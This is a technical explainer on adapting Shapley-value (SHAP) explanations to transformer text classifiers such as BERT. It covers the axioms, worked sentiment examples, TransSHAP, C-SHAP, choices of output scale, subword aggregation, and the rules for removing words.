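# Shapley-value explanations for transformers: how SHAP is adapted to attention and deep language models

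## Shapley values, SHAP and the parts of a transformer that matter here

A Shapley-value explanation of a language model's output assigns a number to each piece of the input text, and these numbers add up to the difference between that output and a baseline. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 5% chance of being positive. Each word's number shows how much it raised or lowered that chance, with the sign giving the direction. An analyst finds the numbers by running the model many times with different words removed and recording how the output changes. The rule for calculating them from those runs, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how people who earn something together might divide it.

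Machine learning adopted the Shapley value mainly through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP makes few assumptions about the model or its input, but Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues point out in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (2022) that this generality limits it on non-tabular data such as text. Their review covers 41 methods that build on SHAP or on Shapley values directly. The core mathematics of these methods is short, and they differ mostly in what people plug into it.

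### Players, coalitions and the average over orderings

The units that can receive credit are the *players*. In text they are usually words or fragments of words, though *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) also allows characters and single neurons. A *coalition* $S$ is any subset of the players that stays in the input while the rest are removed. The *value function* $v(S)$ gives each coalition a number, usually the model's output when only the members of $S$ are present. The players and the value function together make up the *game*.

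Now let the players enter an empty input one at a time. Each arrival changes $v$ by some amount, the player's *marginal contribution*, and the amount depends on who is already there: "good" raises the score of an empty sentence and may lower the score of a sentence that already contains "not". The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over every possible order of arrival. With $n$ players in the set $N$, and with $P_i^R$ for the players that come before $i$ in the ordering $R$,

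$$\phi_i(v)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_i^R\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^R)\right].$$

Many orderings put the same set of players ahead of $i$, so the sum collapses into one over subsets:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\pi_S\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right],\qquad \pi_S=\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}.$$

The weight $\pi_S$ is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to order the members of $S$ before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to order the remaining players after $i$.

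### A worked example: "not very good"

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads a three-word review. Let $v$ be the log odds of positive sentiment, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the model's probability that the text is positive. Zero means even odds, 3 means a probability of about 95%, and −3 means about 5%. The values below are invented, but a reasonable classifier could produce them.

| Words present | $v$ |
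|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| not, very | −1 |
| not, good | −2 |
| very, good | 3 |
| not, very, good | −3 |

Three words can be added in six orders. The order in which they are added is used only in the calculation, and the words present keep their positions in the sentence.

| Order of arrival | "not" adds | "very" adds | "good" adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
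| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| not, good, very | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| very, not, good | −1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| very, good, not | −6 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| good, not, very | −4 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| good, very, not | −6 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −3.17 | −0.17 | 0.33 | −3 |

The subset formula gives the same answer with fewer terms. For "not", it weights the empty coalition and the pair "very, good" by 1/3 each, and the single words "very" and "good" by 1/6 each, which gives $\tfrac13(-1)+\tfrac16(-1)+\tfrac16(-4)+\tfrac13(-6)=-3.17$.

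*Leave-one-out* scores words with less computation by removing one word at a time from the full text and recording the change in output. Here that gives −6 for "not", −1 for "very" and −2 for "good". These add up to −9, although the output moved only from 0 to −3. The two methods also give "good" opposite signs. Its leave-one-out score is negative because "not very" on its own scores −1 and adding "good" lowers that to −3. Leave-one-out measures only what a word adds when it arrives last, and with three players that case carries a third of the weight in the Shapley value.

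Redundancy is a worse problem. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider two parts of an input that play the same critical role, but only one is needed. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so leave-one-out scores both at zero. If the output is 1 when at least one of the two is present and 0 otherwise, each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

### The four axioms, and why only one rule satisfies them

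We average over orderings because no other method satisfies all four of a set of fairly mild conditions.

- *Efficiency*: the scores sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the value with all players minus the value with none.
- *Symmetry*: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i=\phi_j$.
- *Null player*: if $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i=0$.
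- *Additivity*: for two games on the same players, $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$.

The last column of the table of orderings shows efficiency. In each ordering, the contributions add up to the total change in output from the empty input to the full one, so their averages do too.

The four conditions determine a single rule because any game can be written as a sum of pieces, one for each coalition $T$. The piece for $T$ has value $d(T)$ when every member of $T$ is present and zero otherwise. Players outside $T$ are null players in this piece and get zero. Members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and efficiency fixes each score at $d(T)/|T|$. By additivity, a player's score in the full game is the sum of $d(T)/|T|$ over all the coalitions it belongs to.

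In the example, the piece for "not" alone is −1 and the piece for "good" alone is 2. The piece for the pair "not, good" is −3, because the two words score −2 together while their separate pieces add up to +1. The piece for "very, good" is +1, the piece for all three words is −2, and the other pieces are zero. The score of "good" is therefore $2-\tfrac32+\tfrac12-\tfrac23=0.33$, as before.

Authors group the conditions differently. Sobolev, in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Shapley value*, lists three axioms by combining the null-player condition with efficiency. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also list three, but they leave out efficiency and add it afterwards as a further property. The uniqueness result needs efficiency, because doubled Shapley values would still satisfy symmetry, null player and additivity.

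The additivity axiom compares different games, but someone explaining one prediction has only one game, $v$. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms still determine the Shapley value uniquely when they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting the *subgames* of $v$, which are $v$ restricted to some of its players.

### What SHAP added

Researchers had applied Shapley values to predictive models before 2017. Lundberg and Lee's contribution was to show that six existing explanation methods share one form, and that the Shapley value is the only member of that family with certain properties. One of the six is LIME, which perturbs a single input many times and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The shared form is an *additive* explanation,

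$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i,$$

where $M$ is the number of features, $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_0$ is the *base value*, the output with no features known. The explanation is local: it accounts for one prediction on one input, and the same word may score quite differently in the next sentence.

Lundberg and Lee require such an explanation to have three properties. *Local accuracy* means that it equals the model's output when every feature is present, which is the same as efficiency. *Missingness* means that any feature absent from the original input gets a score of zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other features are present, that feature's score must not fall. Building on a 1985 result by Young, they proved that only the Shapley values have all three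 properties.

They also proposed the value function $v(S)=E[f(z)\mid z_S]$, the model's expected output over inputs that match the actual one on the features in $S$. When $S$ is empty, this is $E[f(z)]$, the model's average prediction, which is SHAP's base value. Mosca and colleagues illustrate it with a sentiment model and the sentence "Sorry! I wish that went better". The base value is 0.5 and the output is 0.29, so the word scores must sum to −0.21.

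The scores mean little without the base, which is easy to overlook in a plot of coloured words. If the model's average prediction had been 0.2, the scores for the same sentence and output would sum to +0.09, meaning that the sentence raised the prediction overall.

### Inside a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the *transformer*, a neural-network design, for machine translation. Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer splits the text into *tokens* from a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into *subword tokens*. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which becomes "scroll" and "##ing", where the hash signs mark a continuation. A transformer therefore often computes with units smaller than the words a person would want scored.

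Each token becomes a list of numbers, or vector, called its *embedding*, to which the model adds a code for the token's position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In every layer the token at position $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a content vector $u_i$. (The literature calls $u_i$ the "value", which has nothing to do with the value function of a game.) The *attention weight* from token $i$ to token $j$ is

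$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The layer's attention step computes $\sum_j a_{ij}u_j$ for each token, a mixture of information from the tokens available to it. The weights for each $i$ sum to 1. If one token disappears, the weights on the remaining tokens grow to fill the gap, so a removal disturbs the rest of the computation as well as deleting one contribution.

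A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called *heads*, each with its own weights. The smaller of the two main BERT models has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights for a single sentence. Each layer also passes every token's vector through a small network and adds the old vector to the new one. The attention weights are therefore only part of what the model computes.

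Vaswani and colleagues' design had two halves. The *encoder* processes the whole input with attention in both directions. The *decoder* generates text and blocks attention to later positions, so each prediction depends only on what came before. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is built from the encoder half, while OpenAI's GPT models are decoders. This difference affects which outputs Shapley values can explain. A BERT classifier produces one set of class probabilities for the whole text, whereas a decoder produces a probability for every possible next token and repeats this at each step. In a decoder, removing a word can affect only the computations from that position onwards.

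BERT also uses some tokens that do not correspond to words. One of these, the *classification token*, starts every input. When BERT is used as a classifier, only this token's final vector goes to the output layer, so every word's influence on the label has to pass through it. According to work by Behrendt and colleagues, summarised in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), this bottleneck discards useful context that other tokens and intermediate layers still hold.

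The *mask token* is a placeholder for a hidden word. Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT to fill in blanks. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with the mask token, and had the model predict the originals. They then *fine-tuned* it, which means training it further on labelled examples of a specific task. Devlin and colleagues note that the mask token never appears during fine-tuning, so it may not be a good way to remove a word from a fine-tuned model's input.

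### Measuring faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what the model actually uses, and the usual tests of this also work by removing words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) define two such tests in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let $m(x)_j$ be the model's probability for the class $j$ it predicted on input $x$, and let $r$ be the top-scored tokens. *Comprehensiveness* is $m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$, the drop in probability when those tokens are removed; higher is better. *Sufficiency* is $m(x)_j-m(r)_j$, the drop when only those tokens are kept; lower is better. In the example above, the predicted class is "negative", with probability 0.95, and the token with the largest Shapley value in that direction is "not". Removing "not" lowers the probability to 0.05, for a comprehensiveness of about 0.91. Keeping only "not" lowers it to 0.73, for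 a sufficiency of about 0.22. Both measures depend on how many tokens count as "top", and *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) observes that scores can't be compared between datasets if this cut-off varies by dataset. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average each measure over several cut-offs (the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens) and call the result *AOPC* (area over the perturbation curve). Here, AOPC means the comprehensiveness version unless stated otherwise. In their tests on film reviews, LIME reached an AOPC of 0.187, against 0.058 for random scores. Critics have since shown that a model can be built to score well on such metrics without better explanations.

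### Why text is a hard case

If each token is a player, a text of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ coalitions, so each added token doubles the number. The shortest texts in ERASER average 16 tokens, which gives 65,536 coalitions, a manageable number of model runs. Its commonsense questions average 28 tokens, which gives 268 million. Its film reviews average 774 tokens, or roughly $10^{233}$ coalitions, and its articles on clinical trials average 4,761 tokens. Computing the formula exactly by brute force is therefore impractical for texts longer than a sentence or two. Practical work relies on estimators such as KernelSHAP, which estimates the scores by weighted linear regression on a sample of coalitions.

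There is no natural value to represent an absent word. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing input, which is why SHAP takes an expectation instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three standard ways to represent a missing feature: a fixed reference value, an average over draws from a reference distribution, or an average conditional on the remaining features. In text, an analyst might delete the word, which shifts the positions of everything after it, or replace it with the mask token, a zeroed embedding or another word. The uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which method to use, because it takes the value function $v$ as given.

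The choice of how to remove a word can change the Shapley values. Suppose the analyst in the example masks "not" instead of deleting it. A blank before "very good" could well stand for a negation, so let the model's log odds for that input be 1 instead of 3, with all other values unchanged. The Shapley values become −2.5 for "not", −0.5 for "very" and 0 for "good". They still sum to −3 and satisfy all four axioms, as the original scores did.

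The remaining difficulty is that words interact strongly and their contributions depend on context, which is why Mosca and colleagues call it an oversimplification to measure only the effect of each single word. The Shapley value includes these interactions, but it splits each one equally among the words involved and adds the shares to their individual scores. "Good" scores 0.33 because its shares of the negation nearly cancel its own +2 and its half of the boost from "very". Someone who saw that score could easily conclude that "good" hardly mattered, even though adding it to "very" alone raises the log odds by 3.

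## Choosing the units and the output: TransSHAP and SHAP for BERT classifiers

In the "not very good" example, each word was a player and the output was in log odds. Anyone explaining a real BERT classifier has to choose the players and the output scale before running the model. The players could instead be subwords, phrases or whole sentences, and the output could be a probability. Either change can put a different word at the top of the explanation.

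Subword tokens are the easiest players to set up because the model already computes with them, but they are awkward to read. *Integration of Explainable AI Techniques with Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Thogesan, Nugaliyadde and Wong, 2025) applies token-level SHAP to a film review that praised a "quirky charm". BERT's tokenizer split "quirky" into "qui" and "rky", and each fragment got its own score. Using whole words avoids this. Mosca and colleagues suggest scoring units of several sizes, up to entire sentences. Larger units also leave fewer coalitions to evaluate, but a single score for a sentence can't show which of its words contributed to it.

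### Probability or log odds

A classifier's final layer produces one raw number for each class $c$, the *logit* $z_c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

An analyst can divide up the logit $z_c$, the probability $p_c$ or the log odds of class $c$. With two classes, the log odds are the difference between the two logits, though software documentation often calls the log odds "logits" as well. The raw logit of one class is a poor choice because a word that raises every logit by the same amount would receive a nonzero score without changing any probability.

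Choosing between probability and log odds is harder. Suppose a model's log odds of positive sentiment are −2 on an empty review. Suppose also that "masterpiece" adds 5, "funny" adds 2 and "slow" subtracts 2.5, whatever other words are present. These values are invented. The full review then has log odds of 2.5, a probability of 0.92. The Shapley values on the two scales are:

| Output | "masterpiece" | "funny" | "slow" | Sum |
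|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 5 | 2 | −2.5 | 4.5 |
| Probability | 0.745 | 0.245 | −0.185 | 0.805 |

"Slow" matters more than "funny" in log odds but less in probability. The empty review has a probability of only 0.12, so "slow" has little room to lower it, while "funny" raises it to 0.5. Once "masterpiece" and "funny" are present, the probability is 0.99, and "slow" lowers it only to 0.92. A one-unit change in log odds moves the probability by roughly $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.02 at 0.98. The three words don't interact in log odds, but switching to probability creates interactions, which the Shapley value also divides among them.

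The same reversal appears with a real model. *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a tutorial for the SHAP software library, explains a small BERT-related model's predictions for the same film reviews in both probability and log odds. One reviewer recommends an action film as a rental, "but there is nothing that really blows you away". In probability, "Worth" has the highest score, 0.164, and that "but" has −0.114. In log odds, "but" has the largest score in magnitude, −1.739, compared with 1.247 for "Worth". Approximation may explain part of the difference, since the library scored some stretches of text as single blocks and divided the text differently in the two runs. However, the invented review shows that the ranking can change even when every calculation is exact.

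The efficiency property of Shapley values guarantees that the scores sum to the output's change from its base value, whether the output is a probability or log odds. The tutorial nevertheless justifies its preference for log odds by claiming that probabilities are not additive, so the scores sum to the output only after conversion. Its own results contradict this. The review's probability rises from a base of 0.461 to 0.982, and the probability scores add up to that rise of 0.52, allowing for rounding.

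A better argument for log odds is that they still reflect evidence when the model is nearly certain. Probabilities have the advantage of being the numbers users see and act on, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency both measure changes in probability. An analyst who ranks words by log odds and then tests the ranking with AOPC is therefore using two different scales. Many users will get probabilities without having chosen them, because SHAP's wrapper for text classifiers from the Transformers library doesn't convert to log odds by default.

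### Which class to explain

Each class has its own value function, so a word has one score per class. When the outputs are probabilities, a word's scores across all the classes add up to zero, which follows from the null player and additivity axioms. The class probabilities sum to 1 for every coalition, so every word is a null player in the game that adds them together, and its score in that game is zero. By additivity, that score equals the sum of the word's scores for the separate classes.

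With two classes, the explanation for "negative" is the explanation for "positive" with the signs reversed. With three or more, a word's positive score for "negative" doesn't show whether the word lowered the probability of "neutral" or of "positive". To explain why the model predicted "negative" rather than "neutral", one can divide the difference between those two logits among the words. This difference equals $\ln(p_{\text{negative}}/p_{\text{neutral}})$ and doesn't depend on the logits of other classes.

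SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* applies the method to a BERT classifier that distinguishes six emotions. The output for each emotion is its log odds against the other five combined. For the text "i didnt feel humiliated", the log odds of sadness rise from a baseline of −1.84 to 5.63, a probability above 0.99. "Humiliated" contributes 6.54, "feel" 1.22, "i" −0.20 and "didnt" −0.09. The writer denies feeling humiliated, but the near-zero score for "didnt" suggests that the negation had little effect on the prediction.

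In another text from the same tutorial, "greedy" scores −3.75 for sadness. The word could lower the odds of sadness by raising those of anger or any other emotion, not necessarily joy, and an analyst would have to check the other classes' scores to find out which. The scale matters here too, because the probability of sadness starts at 0.14 and ends near zero, so on the probability scale the scores of all the words would add up to only about −0.13.

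### TransSHAP, step by step

When Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues (2021), in *BERT meets Shapley*, set out to explain BERT classifiers, SHAP's general-purpose estimator was awkward to use with them. KernelSHAP expected a table of numbers in which each column was a feature, and it had no support for models that split words into subwords. Their method, TransSHAP, leaves KernelSHAP alone and puts a translator between it and BERT. It works as follows:

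1. A tokenizer made for tweets splits the text into words, emojis and punctuation marks. The researchers delete apostrophes, quotation marks and all other punctuation except exclamation and question marks.
2. Every distinct fragment has an index number, so the tweet becomes a row of numbers. Each position in the row is a player.
3. KernelSHAP makes many variants of the row by swapping some of the numbers for others.
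4. A custom classifier function turns each variant back into words. BERT's own tokenizer then cuts these words into subwords, and the model classifies the result.
5. The function returns the class probabilities to KernelSHAP, which calculates a score for each word.
6. A bar chart shows the scores in the order of the sentence, above a copy of the text with supporting words in green and opposing words in red.

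The order of steps 3 and 4 matters most. The method perturbs the text while it is still in words and splits it into subwords afterwards, so the pieces of a word are always included or left out together. BERT still receives subwords, but they are never players in the game. A comma can't receive credit because the researchers delete it in the first step, before the game starts.

Kokalj and colleagues demonstrated the method on tweet sentiment, using 87,428 English tweets that people had labelled positive, negative or neutral. They fine-tuned CroSloEngual BERT, a model for Croatian, Slovenian and English, and it reached an accuracy of 66.6%. In one tweet that the model classified as negative, "hate" strongly supported the label and "lol" slightly opposed it.

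Their evaluation was an online survey about the charts. The 38 people who completed it were researchers and doctoral students, most of whom had some experience with classifiers or explanation methods. They all compared three displays of the same example:

| Question | TransSHAP | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout, average score from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.13 | 2.42 |
| Would use it | 42.1% | 44.7% | 34.2% |
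| Votes in the overall ranking | 40.0% | 54.3% | 5.7% |

The respondents preferred TransSHAP's layout but ranked LIME first overall. The margins are small. On the question of use, LIME and TransSHAP differ by one person, since 44.7% of 38 respondents is 17 and 42.1% is 16. The percentages in the last row fit 19, 14 and 2 votes out of 35.

The survey supports only the conclusion that readers like to see word scores in sentence order. Kokalj and colleagues did not test whether the scores were faithful to the model, so these respondents could have rated a clear chart of wrong scores just as highly.

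The scores may also be unreliable because of how TransSHAP replaces words. When KernelSHAP swaps a number in step 3, the new number stands for another word, which TransSHAP chooses at random, without regard to grammar or context. Kokalj and colleagues concede that the resulting sentences may be ungrammatical or carry no information. The scores then depend partly on how BERT classifies incoherent text. The team planned to have a language model propose replacements that fit the part of speech and the context, and expected this to make the scores less variable and quicker to compute.

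### What the SHAP library does now

Much of TransSHAP's translation work is no longer necessary because the current SHAP library accepts any Python function that takes a list of strings and returns scores. The library builds the partial texts with a component called a *masker*. According to SHAP's reference documentation, the text masker hides tokens "according to the given tokenizer", so the choice of tokenizer determines the players. The players are subwords with BERT's tokenizer and words with a word-level tokenizer. In the word-level case, BERT can still apply its own tokenizer inside the model function, which gives the same arrangement as TransSHAP with less code.

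How the tokenizer splits text affects the explanation. The simplest word-level option in SHAP's emotion tutorial cuts the text at every character that is not a letter, a digit or an underscore. It would split "don't" into two players, "don" and "t", so a coalition could keep "don" but lose the negation. A sentiment example in shapiq, another Python library, splits the text at spaces, so contractions stay whole. That example also shifts the output so that the empty coalition has a value of zero. The shift makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change the Shapley values, because a constant added to every coalition's value cancels out of every marginal contribution.

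The masker replaces hidden tokens with the model's mask token, or with an ellipsis if the tokenizer has no mask token, and it can collapse a run of hidden tokens into one. These settings matter. In SHAP's tutorial, when "like this" is hidden in "I like this movie.", the log odds of positive sentiment are 0.60 with two mask tokens and 4.22 with one ellipsis. The masker produces one text for each coalition and doesn't average over possible replacements, so the base value is the model's output on a fully masked text, not the average prediction in Lundberg and Lee's definition. For the tutorial's two film reviews, the same model gives base probabilities of 0.437 and 0.461.

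The units in the plot may be much coarser than the tokenizer's. By default, the library explains text with Partition SHAP, which splits a text into ever smaller groups and may stop before it reaches single tokens. SHAP's *text plot* includes a review in which a passage of 82 tokens has one score, 1.306. When the library summarises scores over many texts, it divides such a block's score equally among its tokens, so each of the 82 would get about 0.016, which does not measure the effect of any individual word. Anyone who reports "token-level SHAP values" from a long text should check how many tokens the software separated.

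### Why adding up subword scores gives a different answer

If the players are subwords, adding up the scores of a word's pieces gives a score for the whole word. *C-SHAP* (Menzio, Fersini and Paris, 2025) describes this as the standard procedure. This sum generally differs from the score the word would have received as a single player.

Treating "very good" as one unit changes the scores in the "not very good" example. With each word as a separate player, the scores are 1/3 for "good", −1/6 for "very" and −19/6 for "not", so "very" and "good" sum to 1/6. If "very good" is one player, adding it to the empty text raises the log odds by 3 and adding it to "not" lowers them by 2. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/2, and the value for "not" is −7/2. Both explanations satisfy the axioms, but for different games, because the two-player game has no coalition that contains "good" without "very".

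The decomposition used for the uniqueness theorem shows exactly when adding up subword scores differs from treating the word as one player. Suppose $k$ of the players in a coalition $T$ are subwords of the word in question. Adding up subword scores gives the word $k/|T|$ of the piece $d(T)$. Treating the word as one player leaves $|T|-k+1$ players to share that piece, so the word gets $1/(|T|-k+1)$ of it. The two fractions are equal when $k=1$ and when every player in $T$ belongs to the word. The word's total scores can therefore differ only when at least two of its subwords interact jointly with something outside it.

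With such interactions, adding token values gives more credit to words that the tokenizer splits into more pieces. Suppose a model's output changes only when "not" and both halves of "quirky" are present. Each of the three tokens gets a third of the change, so "quirky" gets two thirds when its token values are added. It would get half if it were treated as a single player. If the tokenizer had split the word into five pieces, it would get five sixths. Rare words tend to have more pieces, so a rare word can get more of a shared effect than a common word with the same role.

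Using subwords as the players in the Shapley game creates inputs that don't occur when the players are whole words. If a tokenizer splits "unkind" into "un" and "##kind", some coalitions contain "kind" without "un", so the scores depend partly on the model's output for the opposite of what the author wrote. This is useful for studying how the model combines subwords into words, but usually not for explaining a prediction to a reader.

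Partition SHAP behaves differently here because it calculates Owen values, in which players join in groups. According to SHAP's documentation of the method, a group's scores add up to the credit it would have received as one unit. In the example, with "very" and "good" as a group, "very" scores 0 and "good" scores 1/2, which add up to the merged player's score. Subword scores can therefore be added to get a word's score, provided the grouping keeps each word's pieces together.

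### Multi-word terms, phrases and layers

The same reasoning applies to expressions longer than a word. "Interest rate" is a single concept in finance, but its two words can easily receive scores that make little sense separately. Menzio and colleagues addressed this with C-SHAP, which hides and restores all the tokens of such a term together. Using 492 terms from a financial glossary, they explained the predictions of FinBERT, a BERT model for financial sentiment, on statements from the US Federal Reserve. They tested one version that changes only the masking and another that also changes the order in which the software groups tokens, so that the tokens of a term are joined first.

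In their main example, FinBERT gave an 83% probability of positive sentiment to a sentence about the strength of the dollar and "widening interest rate differentials". Some of the scores moved considerably:

| Word | SHAP | C-SHAP, masking only | C-SHAP, masking and grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| interest | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| rate | −0.006 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| widening | 0.052 | 0.044 | 0.076 |
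| differentials | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.018 |

Under ordinary SHAP, the scores for the term's two words have opposite signs and sum to 0.018. Changing only the masking raises the sum to 0.026, and the whole increase comes from "widening". Changing the grouping as well gives 0.024. The scores for the whole sentence add up to about 0.62 in all three versions, so any increase in the term's score is offset by decreases in the scores of other words.

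The largest changes in the last column are for words outside the term. The score for "differentials" falls by almost three quarters, though the glossary constraint doesn't apply to it. Menzio and colleagues count the higher score for "widening" as a correction, but it could equally be a side effect of rearranging the groups. A test that removed the two words from the sentence would help to decide.

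Instead, they asked three finance experts to compare SHAP with the second version of C-SHAP on 75 sentences that mentioned interest rates. The explanations were equivalent for 16 sentences. Of the other 59, all three experts preferred C-SHAP in 49, and at least two preferred it in 54. That is strong agreement, but the experts had to check, among other things, whether "interest" and "rate" had the same direction and magnitude, which C-SHAP is designed to produce. The result shows that experts find C-SHAP's explanations more sensible, but not whether FinBERT uses the term as a unit.

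Thogesan and colleagues work with phrases and also try to follow sentiment through the layers of BERT. Parsing software extracts the noun, verb, adjective and prepositional phrases, and the method replaces a whole phrase with padding tokens, which normally fill the unused space after a short text. They then calculate SHAP scores separately at the embedding layer and the encoder, and add the two sets together. In the review containing "a fresh, quirky charm", that phrase has a negative score at the embedding layer and a positive one at the encoder. They interpret this as context correcting the initial sentiment.

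These scores are hard to interpret, partly because the phrases overlap. Both "to the formula" and "the formula" have scores, as do "forget the movie" and "the movie". Overlapping phrases can't be added or removed independently, so they are not players in a single game, and the efficiency property no longer determines what their scores should add up to. The method also adds scores across two layers. If each layer's scores sum to the change in the model's output, the combined scores sum to twice that change. Averaging would avoid the double counting but would still combine two explanations into one number.

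The evidence is also thin, since Thogesan and colleagues discuss only three sentences in detail. One is a sarcastic complaint that begins "Oh great, another email", which the model wrongly classified as positive. The phrase scores help locate the mistake, since "I just love waiting" pushed the prediction up while "waiting an extra week" pulled it down. The researchers left out human evaluation for lack of time and chose not to compare their scores with those of other explanation methods. Their only baseline is token-level SHAP, following Kokalj and colleagues, and they judge the phrase and layer scores to be better from their own reading of the examples.

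## Deciding what it means to remove a word

After choosing the players and the output, an analyst still has to construct an input for every coalition. For example, if "not" and "good" are the players in "The film was not good" and the other three words always stay in place, the full sentence is the input for the coalition containing both players. The inputs for the other three coalitions depend on what the analyst puts in place of the missing words.

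The table shows invented log odds of positive sentiment from one classifier under five removal rules. The full sentence scores −3 in every row. With two players, a word's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it arrives first and when it arrives second.

| Removal rule | Neither word | Only "not" | Only "good" | Shapley value, "not" | Shapley value, "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | 0 | −1 | 3 | −3.5 | 0.5 |
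| Insert the mask token | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0 |
| Insert a neutral word | 0 | −1 | 2.5 | −3.25 | 0.25 |
| Block attention to the word | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | −3.25 | −0.25 |
| Sample likely replacements | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −3 | −0.5 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms and is calculated exactly, yet "good" counts towards positive sentiment in two rows, against it in two and neither way in one. More computing power wouldn't remove the disagreement, because the removal rule is part of the definition of $v$ and each row therefore describes a different game. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) make the same point about value functions built from attention weights in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*: a new value function creates a proxy game, and the scores from that game need a new interpretation.

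### What each rule does inside a transformer

Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence that the model can handle well, but deleting "good" leaves the fragment "The film was not". Deletion also shortens the input and shifts every later token, so the change in output reflects both the missing word and the new position codes.

Replacing a word with the mask token keeps every other word in its place, but it adds a new vector that the other tokens attend to. The blank could stand for a negation, as in "not very good", which is why the log odds in this invented example are lower than for "The film was good".

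BERT's original training masked only about 15% of the tokens, while a Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight. In a 20-token text, 17 of the 20 possible sizes leave more than 15% of the tokens masked before the scored token is added. Most of the weight therefore falls on inputs with far more masks than BERT was usually trained on.

Replacing a removed word with a neutral one avoids special tokens. In "The film was not good", an analyst could replace "not" with "also" and "good" with "shown", which gives "The film was also shown", "The film was not shown" and "The film was also good". All three are grammatical, but "The film was not shown" makes a new claim, and the model's response to that claim affects the scores. Padding tokens and vectors of zeros are less neutral for a transformer than they look. Software normally blocks attention to padding, so a padding token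 that the model can attend to in the middle of a sentence is an unfamiliar input.

Blocking attention puts nothing in the gap at all. Let $m_j$ be 1 for a token that stays and 0 for one that the analyst removes. The attention weights become

$$a_{ij}=\frac{m_j\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l m_l\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

When "not" is blocked, "good" stays in fifth position and the fourth position contributes nothing. The block has to apply in every head of every layer. Otherwise "not" could affect the vector for "good" in one layer and reach the output through that vector in the next. A complete block works in a BERT classifier because the output layer uses only the classification token's vector. It fails for the last input token in a decoder because the model computes the next word's probabilities from that token's own vector.

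The remaining rule has a language model propose words for the gap and averages the classifier's output over the proposals. For "The film was ___ good", the proposals might include "very", "really" and "not". Putting "not" back is reasonable if removing a word means treating it as unknown, but not if it means treating it as absent. This rule also multiplies the number of classifier runs by the number of proposals.

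### One text, random texts or likely texts

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi compare three value functions, one for each of Sarpong and Commey's ways of representing a missing feature. Let $x$ be the input, $x_S$ the part that the coalition keeps, $x'$ a substitute input and $D$ a distribution of inputs.

$$v_{\text{baseline}}(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{N\setminus S})$$

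$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=E_{x'\sim D}\left[f(x_S,\,x'_{N\setminus S})\right]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=E_{x'\sim D}\left[f(x')\mid x'_S=x_S\right]$$

A *baseline* game replaces each removed word with a fixed substitute, such as a mask token or a hand-picked neutral word. A *marginal* game draws the substitute at random. A *conditional* game draws it only from inputs that agree with the remaining words, which sampling from a language model is meant to approximate. Deletion and attention blocking insert no substitute, but like a baseline game, they give exactly one input per coalition.

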